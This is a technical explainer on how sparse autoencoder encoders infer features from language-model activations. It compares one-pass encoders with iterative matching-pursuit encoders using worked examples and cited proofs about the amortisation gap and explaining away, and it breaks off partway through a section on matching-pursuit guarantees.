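# Iterative sparse inference and explaining away in sparse autoencoder encoders

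## What does the encoder of a sparse autoencoder do, and what is explaining away?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of the larger network produces for one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE's encoder turns the activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation.

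Most encoders score every direction in a single pass, regardless of whether another direction already accounts for the same part of the activation. Fewer encoders work in steps, so that using one direction lowers the scores of similar ones. The difference matters because the learned directions overlap, so an activation that contains one direction also slightly matches similar ones.

### Activations as sparse sums

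Single neurons are often poor units for analyzing a neural network because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has only 512 directions at right angles to one another. As O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, exponentially more directions fit if small deviations from right angles are allowed. These directions interfere with one another, so a measurement along one picks up some of whatever lies along the others. A network can tolerate this interference as long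 as only a few features are active at once.

To undo this packing, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for a set of directions such that any given activation is a weighted sum of a few of them. The matrix of learned directions, $D$, is the dictionary, and each of its columns is an atom. A latent is the unit whose activation is the coefficient of one atom, and the vector $z$ of all latent activations for one input is the sparse code. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that fires on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the language model's prediction of a following "s" dropped more than that of any other token. Dictionaries have since grown very large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on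 activations from GPT-4.

The assumption underneath all this is the linear representation hypothesis. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state it as three conditions on an activation that is approximately $Dz$:

- the dictionary has far more atoms than the activation has dimensions;
- the inner product of any two unit-length atoms is at most some small number $\varepsilon$ in absolute value;
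- at most $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of atoms.

The second condition bounds the dictionary's coherence, which is how strongly its atoms overlap. The first condition keeps the coherence above zero, because so many atoms cannot all be at right angles to each other.

### The standard encoder

For an activation $x$, the standard SAE computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

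Here $W$ is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent; $b$ holds one bias per latent; $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back; and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries to zero. To score latent $i$, the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with row $i$ of $W$ and adds a bias. Cunningham and colleagues tied $W$ to $D$, so that each row of $W$ was the matching atom. Most later SAEs learn the two matrices separately.

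Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the number of active latents for an input, averaged over many inputs. Variance explained is one minus a normalised error, for which Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. For a dictionary of a given size the two pull against each other, since fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. Neither number settles whether the atoms are worth having. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, by placing atoms densely throughout the space, and would reveal no structure at all.

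The common SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero, and its training adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. That penalty also shrinks the coefficients of latents that should be active, which worsens reconstruction. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced ReLU with JumpReLU and penalised L0 directly. JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold learned for each latent and leaves higher scores unchanged. TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input and needs no sparsity penalty.

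*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that inputs can use different numbers of latents. In the paper's tests, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective and can keep any of these encoders. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents therefore have to be general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the additional reconstructions make training take more compute.

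TopK and BatchTopK create a kind of competition among latents during training, because they keep only a limited number of the highest scores. But keeping one latent does not lower another's score, so two latents with nearly identical atoms can both be kept because of the same evidence.

### Inference and dictionary learning

An SAE has to learn which atoms its dictionary should contain (dictionary learning) and find which of those atoms explain a particular input (inference).

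Classical sparse coding separates finding the codes from learning the dictionary, and alternates between the two. It holds the dictionary fixed and searches, for each input, for the code $z$ that minimises $\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, then holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary. An SAE instead trains the encoder and dictionary together by gradient descent, and the trained encoder computes a code for any new input in one forward pass, without a search. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate optimisation for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code such an encoder can give and the best code an unrestricted search could find.

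Limiting computation is a good practical reason to accept the gap. Shu and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used 4 billion tokens to train dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for dictionaries of a million. At that scale, even ten steps of search per token would add substantial computation.

An iterative encoder goes back to working on each input individually. It starts from an initial code, compares the input with the code's reconstruction, revises or extends the code, and repeats. Researchers can use one in two ways, and experiments with them test different things. They can keep a trained SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with an iterative search, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation. This changes the codes but not the dictionary's atoms. Or they can train with the iterative encoder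 from the start, which also changes the dictionary, because every update to the atoms depends on the encoder's codes. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, stress that poor codes give the dictionary a poor learning signal, and that a poor dictionary limits what even perfect inference can find. A disappointing result from a swapped encoder is therefore weak evidence about an SAE trained with that encoder throughout.

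Inference is hard even when the dictionary is exactly right. Suppose $x = Dz$ with no noise and unit-length atoms $d_i$. Projecting the input onto atom $i$ gives

$$d_i^\top x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, z_j.$$

The first term is the desired coefficient, and the sum is interference from every other active feature, weighted by overlap. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.6, and the input is the first atom alone with coefficient 1. The projections are 1 and 0.6, so a tied encoder with a threshold of 0.5 activates both latents, although the second feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes this false positive, but it also keeps the second latent off when its feature is present alone at a strength of 0.65. Learning $W$ separately from $D$ helps with two atoms, since the second row of $W$ can be perpendicular to the first atom. In an overcomplete dictionary,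 a row cannot be perpendicular to all the other atoms, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that under superposition a standard one-pass encoder always leaves some amortisation gap.

### Explaining away

In this example, the second latent has no way to take the first into account. In probability theory, this missing step is called explaining away, which is the drop in support for one cause of an observation when another cause accounts for it.

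Vafaii and colleagues illustrate explaining away with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rains on one day in five, that the sprinkler independently runs on one day in five, and that either is enough to wet the lawn. The lawn is then wet on 36 days in 100, and the sprinkler ran on 20 of those, so seeing a wet lawn raises the probability that the sprinkler ran from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent. If the roof is also wet, and only rain can reach it, then rain is certain. Rain is enough to explain the wet lawn, so the probability that the sprinkler ran falls back to 20 per cent. The wet roof is evidence about the sprinkler only indirectly, because it makes rain more likely.

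In an SAE, rain and sprinkler would be two latents. The rain atom has a lawn component and a roof component, and the sprinkler atom has only a lawn component, so they overlap. If the encoder scores the sprinkler by the lawn alone, a wet roof doesn't change the score. The encoder could give the roof a negative weight in that score, but a given roof value would then subtract the same amount whatever the state of the lawn. Vafaii and colleagues proved that no fixed weighting of this sort can reproduce the correct probability in general.

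Iterative encoders obtain the effect from the residual, the part of the input that the current code has not reconstructed: $r = x - Dz$, leaving the offset aside. Scoring the atoms against the residual instead of the input gives

$$D^\top r = D^\top x - D^\top D z.$$

The matrix $D^\top D$ is the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of atoms. Its off-diagonal entries measure how strongly latents compete. When latent $j$ is active with coefficient $z_j$, the score of latent $i$ falls by $(d_i^\top d_j)z_j$, the same interference term that distorted the projection above. If the two atoms point in partly opposite directions, this term is negative and latent $j$ raises the score of latent $i$. In the example with an overlap of 0.6, once the first latent has its coefficient of 1, the residual is zero and the second latent's score drops from 0.6 to 0. The correction depends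 on the code it starts from, so if an early step wrongly assigns the coefficient to the second latent, the subtraction lowers the first latent's score instead.

Tests of such encoders repeatedly examine two defects of trained SAEs, absorption and hedging. In absorption, a general latent, such as one for punctuation marks, fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent, such as one for commas, has taken over its direction on those inputs. In hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described in *Feature Hedging*, a correlated feature gets mixed into a latent because the SAE is too narrow to give that feature its own latent.

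### From matching pursuit to SAEs and back

Iterative encoders are much older than SAEs on language models. In 1993 Mallat and Zhang published matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that best fits the residual and subtracts its contribution. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding (1996, 1997), motivated by the organisation of sensory representations in animals, learned the dictionary along with the codes. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) of Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004) alternates a small step that reduces the reconstruction error with a step that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The locally competitive algorithm of Rozell and colleagues (2008) computes the codes through the dynamics of a network whose units inhibit one another. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA (2010) replaced ISTA's iterations with a fixed number of steps with learned weights. When Cunningham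 and colleagues, and a team at Anthropic, applied dictionary learning to language models in 2023, they used one-pass encoders, which Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 by 2024. In 2025 Costa and colleagues returned to iterative encoding with MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit on its own dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues, who proposed another iterative method in 2026, describe the earlier results on language models as mixed.

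## Why can a latent that reads one fixed projection not discount its competitors?

In a one-pass encoder, each latent depends on a single number, the projection of the activation onto the latent's row of $W$. If two activations give the same number, the latent responds identically to both, whichever features produced them. Biases, thresholds and other nonlinearities act only on this number, so they cannot recover information the projection removed.

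### Three atoms in a plane

A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Take three atoms of length 1 in two dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.8, 0.6).$$

The directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at right angles. The third direction has an inner product of 0.8 with $d_1$ and 0.6 with $d_2$. Suppose the encoder has tied weights and a latent fires whenever its score exceeds 0.9, with that score as its coefficient.

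| Input | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $d_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| $d_3$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| $2d_3$ | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The encoder handles each atom correctly at strength 1. When the third atom has strength 2, all three latents fire, although only one feature is present. The reconstruction is then $1.6d_1 + 1.2d_2 + 2d_3 = (3.2, 2.4)$, twice the input. Interference grows with the strength of the feature that causes it, but the threshold is fixed. Raising the threshold to 1.7 would keep latents 1 and 2 off for this input, but $3d_3$ would still activate both.

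Separate encoder weights do not solve the problem. Suppose latent 1 has weights $w = (a, b)$ and fires when $w^\top x$ exceeds a threshold $\theta \geq 0$. It should fire on $d_1$, fire on $d_1 + d_2$, and stay silent on every positive multiple of $d_3$. The first two demands mean that $a > \theta$ and $a + b > \theta$, so both quantities are positive. But $d_3$ lies between the two inputs on which the latent has to fire:

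$$d_3 = 0.2\,d_1 + 0.6\,(d_1 + d_2).$$

The score on $c\,d_3$ is therefore $c\,[0.2a + 0.6(a + b)]$, which is positive and grows without limit as $c$ increases. It eventually passes any threshold, so latent 1 fires on an input that contains only feature 3. A negative threshold also fails, because the latent would then fire on an activation of zero and on small multiples of $d_3$.

Without $d_2$, a linear encoder can separate $d_1$ and $d_3$ perfectly even though they overlap, so overlap alone does not cause this failure. The row $(1, -4/3)$ gives 1 on $d_1$ and 0 on $d_3$, and the row $(0, 5/3)$ gives 0 on $d_1$ and 1 on $d_3$, so together they recover the coefficients of any weighted sum of the two atoms. Any set of linearly independent atoms, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, has an encoder matrix $W$ for which $WD$ is the identity, so every latent returns its own coefficient.

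Putting $d_2$ back breaks the scheme. On $d_1 + d_2$ the row $(1, -4/3)$ gives $-1/3$, so latent 1 stays inactive even though its feature is present. The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels $d_3$, but it subtracts just as much when $d_2$ supplies that coordinate. Three atoms in two dimensions cannot be linearly independent, and here no row can respond to $d_1$ while cancelling both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Without noise, then, the difficulty comes from overcompleteness, which means having more atoms than dimensions.

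### A gap even where exact recovery is possible

One objection to this example is that the activation $(1, 1)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $1.25\,d_3 + 0.25\,d_2$, so no encoder could tell which pair produced it without further knowledge about the features. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues on the amortisation gap avoids this objection because it assumes conditions under which a correct answer exists and a search can find it.

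Suppose that there are $N$ features, that at most $k$ of them are active at once, with $k \geq 2$, and that any such combination can occur. A linear map packs them into $M$ dimensions, where

$$k \log \frac{N}{k} \leq M < N.$$

The map also has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, so different sparse codes don't produce the same activation. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that the sparse code can then be recovered up to the signs of its entries. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity still has an amortisation gap above zero.

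The proof uses the rank of an $N \times N$ table of scores, with one row per input and one column per latent. Each of the $N$ inputs has a different single feature active. Every score is a linear function of an $M$-dimensional activation, so at most $M$ rows can be linearly independent. For a ReLU encoder to be correct, each diagonal score must equal the active feature's coefficient, and all other scores must be zero or less.

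Features can be recovered one at a time because off-diagonal scores may be negative. For example, three atoms at 120 degrees to one another in a plane have positive scores with themselves and negative scores with each other. The contradiction arises when two features are active together. The score of latent 1 on features 1 and 2 together is the sum of its scores on each alone, so if it scores $-0.5$ on feature 2, its coefficient comes out 0.5 too low. Exact recovery therefore requires every off-diagonal score to be zero. A table with nonzero entries only on its diagonal has $N$ independent rows, but this table can have at most $M$, which is smaller than $N$.

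O'Neill and colleagues describe this as a worst-case claim about recovering every sparse code exactly. They contrast it with earlier proofs that a ReLU autoencoder can identify the active features with high probability if its weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a suitable random distribution. The results are compatible because an encoder can succeed on most inputs and still fail on some.

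They also measured the shortfall on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. In one test they trained encoders directly on the true codes, so no dictionary had to be learned. The average correlation with the true coefficients was about 0.1 higher for a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units than for the standard encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The larger network does not iterate or explicitly subtract anything, so extra depth can narrow the gap without a residual.

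### The useful direction changes with the input

Real activations do not reveal their features with certainty, so a fairer demand on an encoder may be the right probability that a feature is present. Vafaii and colleagues studied this demand in a Bernoulli-Gaussian model:

$$x = \sum_j z_j d_j + \epsilon.$$

Each $z_j$ is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest, where $\pi_j$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The target is $p(z_i = 1 \mid x)$, the posterior probability that feature $i$ is active given the activation $x$.

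Their Proposition 4.1 concerns any atom $d_i$ that is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom. For the latent of such an atom, no weights $w$, bias $b$ and scalar function $f$ satisfy

$$f(w^\top x + b) = p(z_i = 1 \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The function $f$ can have any shape, so a better nonlinearity would not help.

The proof follows how the evidence for a feature changes as the activation moves. Evidence here means the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the feature is present divided by the probability that it is absent. With only two atoms, the gradient of the log-odds of feature 1 is

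$$d_1 + \Delta(x)\, d_2, \qquad \Delta(x) = p(z_2 = 1 \mid z_1 = 1, x) - p(z_2 = 1 \mid z_1 = 0, x).$$

The gradient points in the direction where the evidence for feature 1 rises fastest. The quantity $\Delta$ measures how much the probability of feature 2 depends on whether feature 1 is present. If the activation already determines whether feature 2 is present, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the gradient is $d_1$. If feature 2 is likely only when feature 1 is absent, $\Delta$ is close to $-1$ and the gradient tilts away from $d_2$. The gradient's direction therefore varies with the input. A function of $w^\top x + b$ can change only along $w$, so its gradient is always parallel to $w$ and cannot match one whose direction varies.

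How far the direction turns depends on how strong the features are compared with the noise. If the model contains only $d_1$ and $d_3$ from the three-atom example, both with length 1, the gradient for feature 1 never turns more than about 8 degrees away from $d_1$. If both atoms are four times as long, it turns by up to 71 degrees and nearly lines up with $d_1 - d_3$. For inputs where this happens, one of the two features is almost certainly present but it is unclear which, so the useful evidence is the projection onto $d_1 - d_3$. For other inputs it is the projection onto $d_1$, but the encoder has to use the same row of $W$ for both.

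With more atoms, every competitor adds its own term $\Delta_k d_k$ to the gradient. Vafaii and colleagues first move the input far out in a direction that removes doubt about every other feature. The gradient then approaches $d_i$, so $w$ would have to be parallel to $d_i$. Next they follow a path along which only one overlapping competitor, together with any atoms parallel to it, stays in doubt. The gradient has a component that $w$ lacks somewhere on this path.

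Vafaii and colleagues describe the proposition as a generalisation of the result by O'Neill and colleagues, and it does extend that result. It allows any scalar function, whereas the earlier proof works with ReLU. It also applies to each latent individually, while the rank argument shows only that the encoder as a whole must fail somewhere. The only exceptions are atoms orthogonal to all the others. An overcomplete dictionary without parallel atoms can have at most $M - 1$ of these, and almost every dictionary has none.

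The proposition also holds without overcompleteness, since two overlapping atoms in two dimensions are enough. The linear encoder for $d_1$ and $d_3$ was perfect only because there was no noise, so it does not contradict the proposition. Its row $(1, -4/3)$ cancels $d_3$ but has length $5/3$, which makes the noise in the score two thirds larger. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely feature 3 is to be present, and a fixed row cannot adjust to that likelihood.

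The older theorem is broader in other respects. It allows features of any strength and does not rely on probabilities, while the proposition assumes independent features that are either off or on at one fixed strength. Features in a language model vary in strength and often occur together, so neither result describes them exactly.

### Which encoders the proposition covers

The proposition applies to any encoder that computes each latent from one projection of the input. Vafaii and colleagues list ReLU and JumpReLU encoders (including those of Gemma Scope), as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK encoders that use a fixed threshold instead of the comparison across the batch. They also list gated SAEs with shared weights. A gated SAE decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, but with shared weights both decisions depend on the same projection. Training the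 encoder separately from the decoder makes no difference, because the proposition holds for any weights.

TopK is an exception because whether a latent fires depends on how its score ranks among all the others, and therefore on many projections. A strong competitor can push a latent out of the top $k$, which could not happen if the latent's activation depended on a single projection.

This competition is weak, however, because the scores do not change. In the three-atom example, the input $2d_3$ gives scores of 1.6, 1.2 and 2. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only latent 3 and gets the code exactly right, because the number of features happens to equal $k$. With $k = 2$, it also keeps latent 1 at its full score of 1.6, although latent 3 already accounts for the entire input.

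Ranking latents by score can also pick the wrong one even when $k$ equals the number of features present. The input $2d_3 + 0.3d_2 = (1.6, 1.5)$ contains features 2 and 3, and its scores are 1.6, 1.5 and 2.18. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps latents 1 and 3, so it includes feature 1, which is absent, and misses feature 2. Subtracting $2.18\,d_3$, the part of the input that latent 3 explains by itself, would leave $(-0.144, 0.192)$, on which latent 2 scores higher than latent 1.

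The rank argument also applies to TopK encoders. O'Neill and colleagues give their proof for ReLU, but the step with pairs of features works for any encoder that leaves the scores it keeps unchanged. When two features are active, even if a TopK encoder keeps the right two latents, each coefficient it outputs still includes interference from the other feature.

### How large is the error?

The proof that exact inference is impossible does not show whether the error is large enough to matter. Vafaii and colleagues computed the error for one small case, a noisy version of the rain and sprinkler example. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's and nothing to the roof's. Each has a prior probability of 0.1. They searched numerically for the best single-projection encoder, varying both the projections and the scalar functions, and compared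 it with iterative inference run until it settled.

They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior, which is zero when the two probability distributions agree. It averaged 0.0216 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for the single-projection encoder and 0.0085 for iterative inference. The first is about two and a half times the second, but both are small.

The average hides differences between individual observations. For example, the lawn may be equally wet in two observations, but the roof is halfway between its typical dry and wet values in the first and fully wet in the second.

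| Probability that the sprinkler ran | Roof halfway | Roof wet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Iterative inference | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best single projection | 0.139 | 0.064 |

The best single projection lowers the sprinkler's probability when the roof is wet because it gives the roof a negative weight, about a third the size of the lawn's weight. This discount is fixed, so the probability is too low when rain is uncertain and too high when rain is nearly certain. Iterative inference is closer in both cases but still not exact, because it treats the two causes as independent given the evidence.

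A trained encoder can learn fixed discounts of this kind for features that often occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap between two atoms matters only to the extent that their latents are active together. They define the effective interference between two latents as the inner product of their atoms times the average product of their activations. Two latents whose atoms have an inner product of 0.8 have no effective interference if they never fire on the same input.

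They also worked out how an encoder can accommodate the interference that remains. For a latent $i$ that is active, with encoder row $w_i$ and residual $r$,

$$0 = (w_i^\top d_i - 1)\,z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top d_j)\,z_j + b_i + w_i^\top r.$$

The first term measures how far the latent's response to its own atom departs from 1. The sum is cross-talk from the other active latents, and the remaining terms are the bias and the row's response to the residual. The terms have to cancel on every input, but the bias is the same for every input. Suppose cross-talk adds 0.2 to a latent's score on half of the inputs where it fires and 0.6 on the other half. A bias of $-0.4$ removes the average but leaves an error of $\pm 0.2$. A one-pass encoder can therefore discount a competitor's average contribution, but not its contribution to a particular input.

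Training can also change the atoms. An encoder with tied weights of length 1 and no bias cannot offset the cross-talk. Costa and Tolooshams showed that good reconstruction then pushes atoms whose latents fire together towards orthogonality. They observed this selective reduction of overlap in SAEs trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Biases, adjustable encoder weights and separate encoder directions allow more overlap. Orthogonal atoms make one-pass inference easy, but they cannot both match two true features that overlap, so an error in the dictionary replaces part of the inference problem.

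Costa and Tolooshams note that the amortisation gap can be small on inputs like those seen in training. But they take the set of active latents as given, so their analysis covers errors in the coefficients, not false firings like those on $2d_3$.

A test with supervised probes gives better evidence about firing. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated synthetic activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. For each of the 4,096 most frequent features, they trained a logistic-regression probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a bias and turns the result into a probability. The proposition covers such probes. Unlike an SAE, each probe learns from labels that mark when its feature is present.

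The probes reached a mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.974. Their precision, the share of firings that are correct, averaged 0.980, and their recall, the share of a feature's occurrences that they detect, averaged 0.968. The best SAE in the same benchmark reached an F1 of about 0.88. Single projections can therefore detect these features well, but the SAEs did not find those projections. Most of the SAEs' F1 shortfall must come from something other than the form of the encoder. Two possible causes are the lack of labels and the SAEs having only 4,096 latents for all 16,384 features.

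A rough calculation suggests why linear detection works so well here. The activations have an average length of 28, so their component along a random direction in 768 dimensions is typically about 1, while an active feature typically has a strength between 4 and 5. Most of the interference is a sum of many small contributions that partly cancel, so a threshold can separate it from the signal. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15, far below the 0.8 between $d_1$ and $d_3$, so we can't use the probes to judge how well linear detection works for features that overlap heavily.

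Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest that more flexible encoders can fit the interference instead of the features, which would help explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat in practice. But their probes only have to detect whether a feature is present. An SAE also needs coefficients that reconstruct the activation, and interference can distort them even when exactly the right latents fire.

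## How does a matching-pursuit encoder suppress competitors?

A matching-pursuit encoder activates one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution from the input before scoring the others again. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues tested MP-SAE, which uses this encoder, on images of handwritten digits. They applied it to larger networks in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025).

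### The algorithm line by line

The encoder needs an activation $x$, a dictionary $D$ whose atoms have length 1, the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and a number of steps $T$. It starts with an empty code and the residual $r^{(0)} = x - b_{\text{pre}}$. Step $t$ then consists of three operations:

1. Select the atom with the largest inner product with the residual: $j_t = \arg\max_i \, d_i^\top r^{(t-1)}$.
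2. Use that inner product as the coefficient: $c_t = d_{j_t}^\top r^{(t-1)}$.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution: $r^{(t)} = r^{(t-1)} - c_t\, d_{j_t}$.

For an atom of length 1, subtracting $c_t$ times the atom leaves a smaller residual than subtracting any other multiple of it. After $T$ steps, each latent's activation is the sum of the coefficients it has received. The code has at most $T$ nonzero entries, and fewer if the encoder selected some latent more than once.

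The third operation suppresses competitors. Taking the inner product of both sides with any atom $d_i$ gives

$$d_i^\top r^{(t)} = d_i^\top r^{(t-1)} - (d_i^\top d_{j_t})\, c_t.$$

Each step subtracts $c_t$ times the selected latent's column of the Gram matrix from the scores. The selected latent's own score drops to zero because its overlap with itself is 1.

The subtraction also changes which projection of the input matters to a latent. Leaving the offset aside, suppose the encoder selects atom 3 first. The score of latent 2 is then

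$$d_2^\top\big(x - (d_3^\top x)\, d_3\big) = \big(d_2 - (d_2^\top d_3)\, d_3\big)^\top x.$$

Latent 2 at first responded to the input along $d_2$, but now responds along $d_2$ with the part parallel to $d_3$ removed. The impossibility result of Vafaii and colleagues concerns latents that depend on one fixed projection, so it does not cover this encoder. For a given sequence of selections, each coefficient is still a linear function of the input, so all the nonlinearity comes from the choice of atoms.

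### The three-atom example again

One-pass encoders had trouble with the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ on the input $2d_3$, where the scores are 1.6, 1.2 and 2. Matching pursuit selects latent 3 with coefficient 2 and subtracts $2d_3$ from the input. This lowers the score of latent 1 by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ and that of latent 2 by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so both fall to exactly zero. One step reconstructs the input, and would do so at any strength of feature 3.

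On the input $2d_3 + 0.3d_2$, where TopK missed feature 2, matching pursuit selects the correct two latents, first 3 and then 2. Their coefficients are 2.18 and 0.192 instead of 2 and 0.3, because the first step included part of feature 2's contribution in latent 3's coefficient.

The input $d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1)$ goes badly:

| Step | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Selection | Length of residual afterwards |
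|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | latent 3 at 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | $-0.12$ | 0.16 | 0 | latent 2 at 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $-0.12$ | 0 | $-0.096$ | latent 2 at 0 | 0.12 |

Feature 3 is absent, but its latent has by far the largest activation. The first selection has also suppressed the latent for feature 1 below zero, although that feature is present at full strength. The tied one-pass encoder with a threshold of 0.9 would detect feature 1, but it would activate all three latents and miss the input by 1.4, more than ten times the matching-pursuit error. The encoder that reconstructs an input better may therefore not be the one that detects its features better.

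Orthogonal matching pursuit is a variant that uses least squares to recompute the coefficients of all selected atoms after each selection. On $(1, 1)$ it makes the same two selections but changes the coefficients from 1.4 and 0.16 to 1.25 and 0.25. This makes the reconstruction exact, but the code still includes feature 3 and omits feature 1, because refitting does not replace atoms already selected. On $2d_3 + 0.3d_2$, refitting recovers the true coefficients, 2 and 0.3.

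### Mistakes that later steps cannot undo

The encoder fails on $(1, 1)$ partly because two different pairs of atoms produce that activation. Adding a third dimension removes this ambiguity. We keep $d_1$ and $d_2$ along the first two axes and set $d_3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$, which has length 1 up to rounding and an overlap of 0.6 with each of the others. The three atoms are linearly independent, so each activation has only one code, and without noise a one-pass linear encoder can find it.

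Matching pursuit still gives the wrong code for $d_1 + d_2$. The scores are 1, 1 and 1.2, so it selects latent 3 at 1.2, which lowers the other two scores to 0.28. The next two steps select latents 1 and 2 at 0.28 each. This lowers latent 3's score to $-0.336$, which indicates that its coefficient is too large. But the algorithm of Costa and colleagues, as printed, selects the largest signed score, which is now zero, so further steps leave the code at $(0.28, 0.28, 1.2)$ and the length of the residual at 0.63.

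After each step, the selected atom has a score of zero, so the largest score at the next step cannot be negative. Every coefficient from the second step on is therefore zero or positive. Early selections suppress the latents that come later, but no later selection can reduce an activation that an earlier one set too high.

Mallat and Zhang's original algorithm selects the latent with the largest absolute score. In the three-dimensional example, its fourth step would select latent 3 again with coefficient $-0.336$, which reduces that latent's activation from 1.2 to 0.864. Latents 1 and 2 then rise and latent 3 falls again, with each round multiplying latent 3's activation by 0.72. The code approaches the correct answer, $(1, 1, 0)$, over many steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches it in three steps, because by then it has selected all three atoms and the refit sets latent 3 to zero.

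A drawback of allowing negative coefficients is that a feature that is present can get a negative activation. On $(1, 1)$ in the plane, the absolute-value rule would give latent 1 an activation of $-0.12$ at the third step, even though its feature is present at strength 1. The reconstruction would still be perfect.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* lists greedy selection as a limitation, since the best choice at each step may not lead to the best code overall. It also notes that the method may be brittle under extreme noise, although the other SAEs tested failed there too.

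### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues restate three classical properties of matching pursuit. The first is that the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected:

$$d_{j_t}^\top r^{(t)} = d_{j_t}^\top r^{(t-1)} - \|d_{j_t}\|^2 c_t = c_t - c_t = 0.$$

The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest atom. In the table above, it is orthogonal to $d_3$ after the first step, but the second selection changes this and leaves latent 3 with a score of $-0.096$. Orthogonal matching pursuit keeps the residual orthogonal to every selected atom by refitting all their coefficients after each selection. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that trained MP-SAEs often come close to this without the refit. That is an observation about the dictionaries they learned and does not follow from the algorithm.

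The second property is that the error never increases:

$$\|r^{(t)}\|^2 = \|r^{(t-1)}\|^2 - c_t^2.$$

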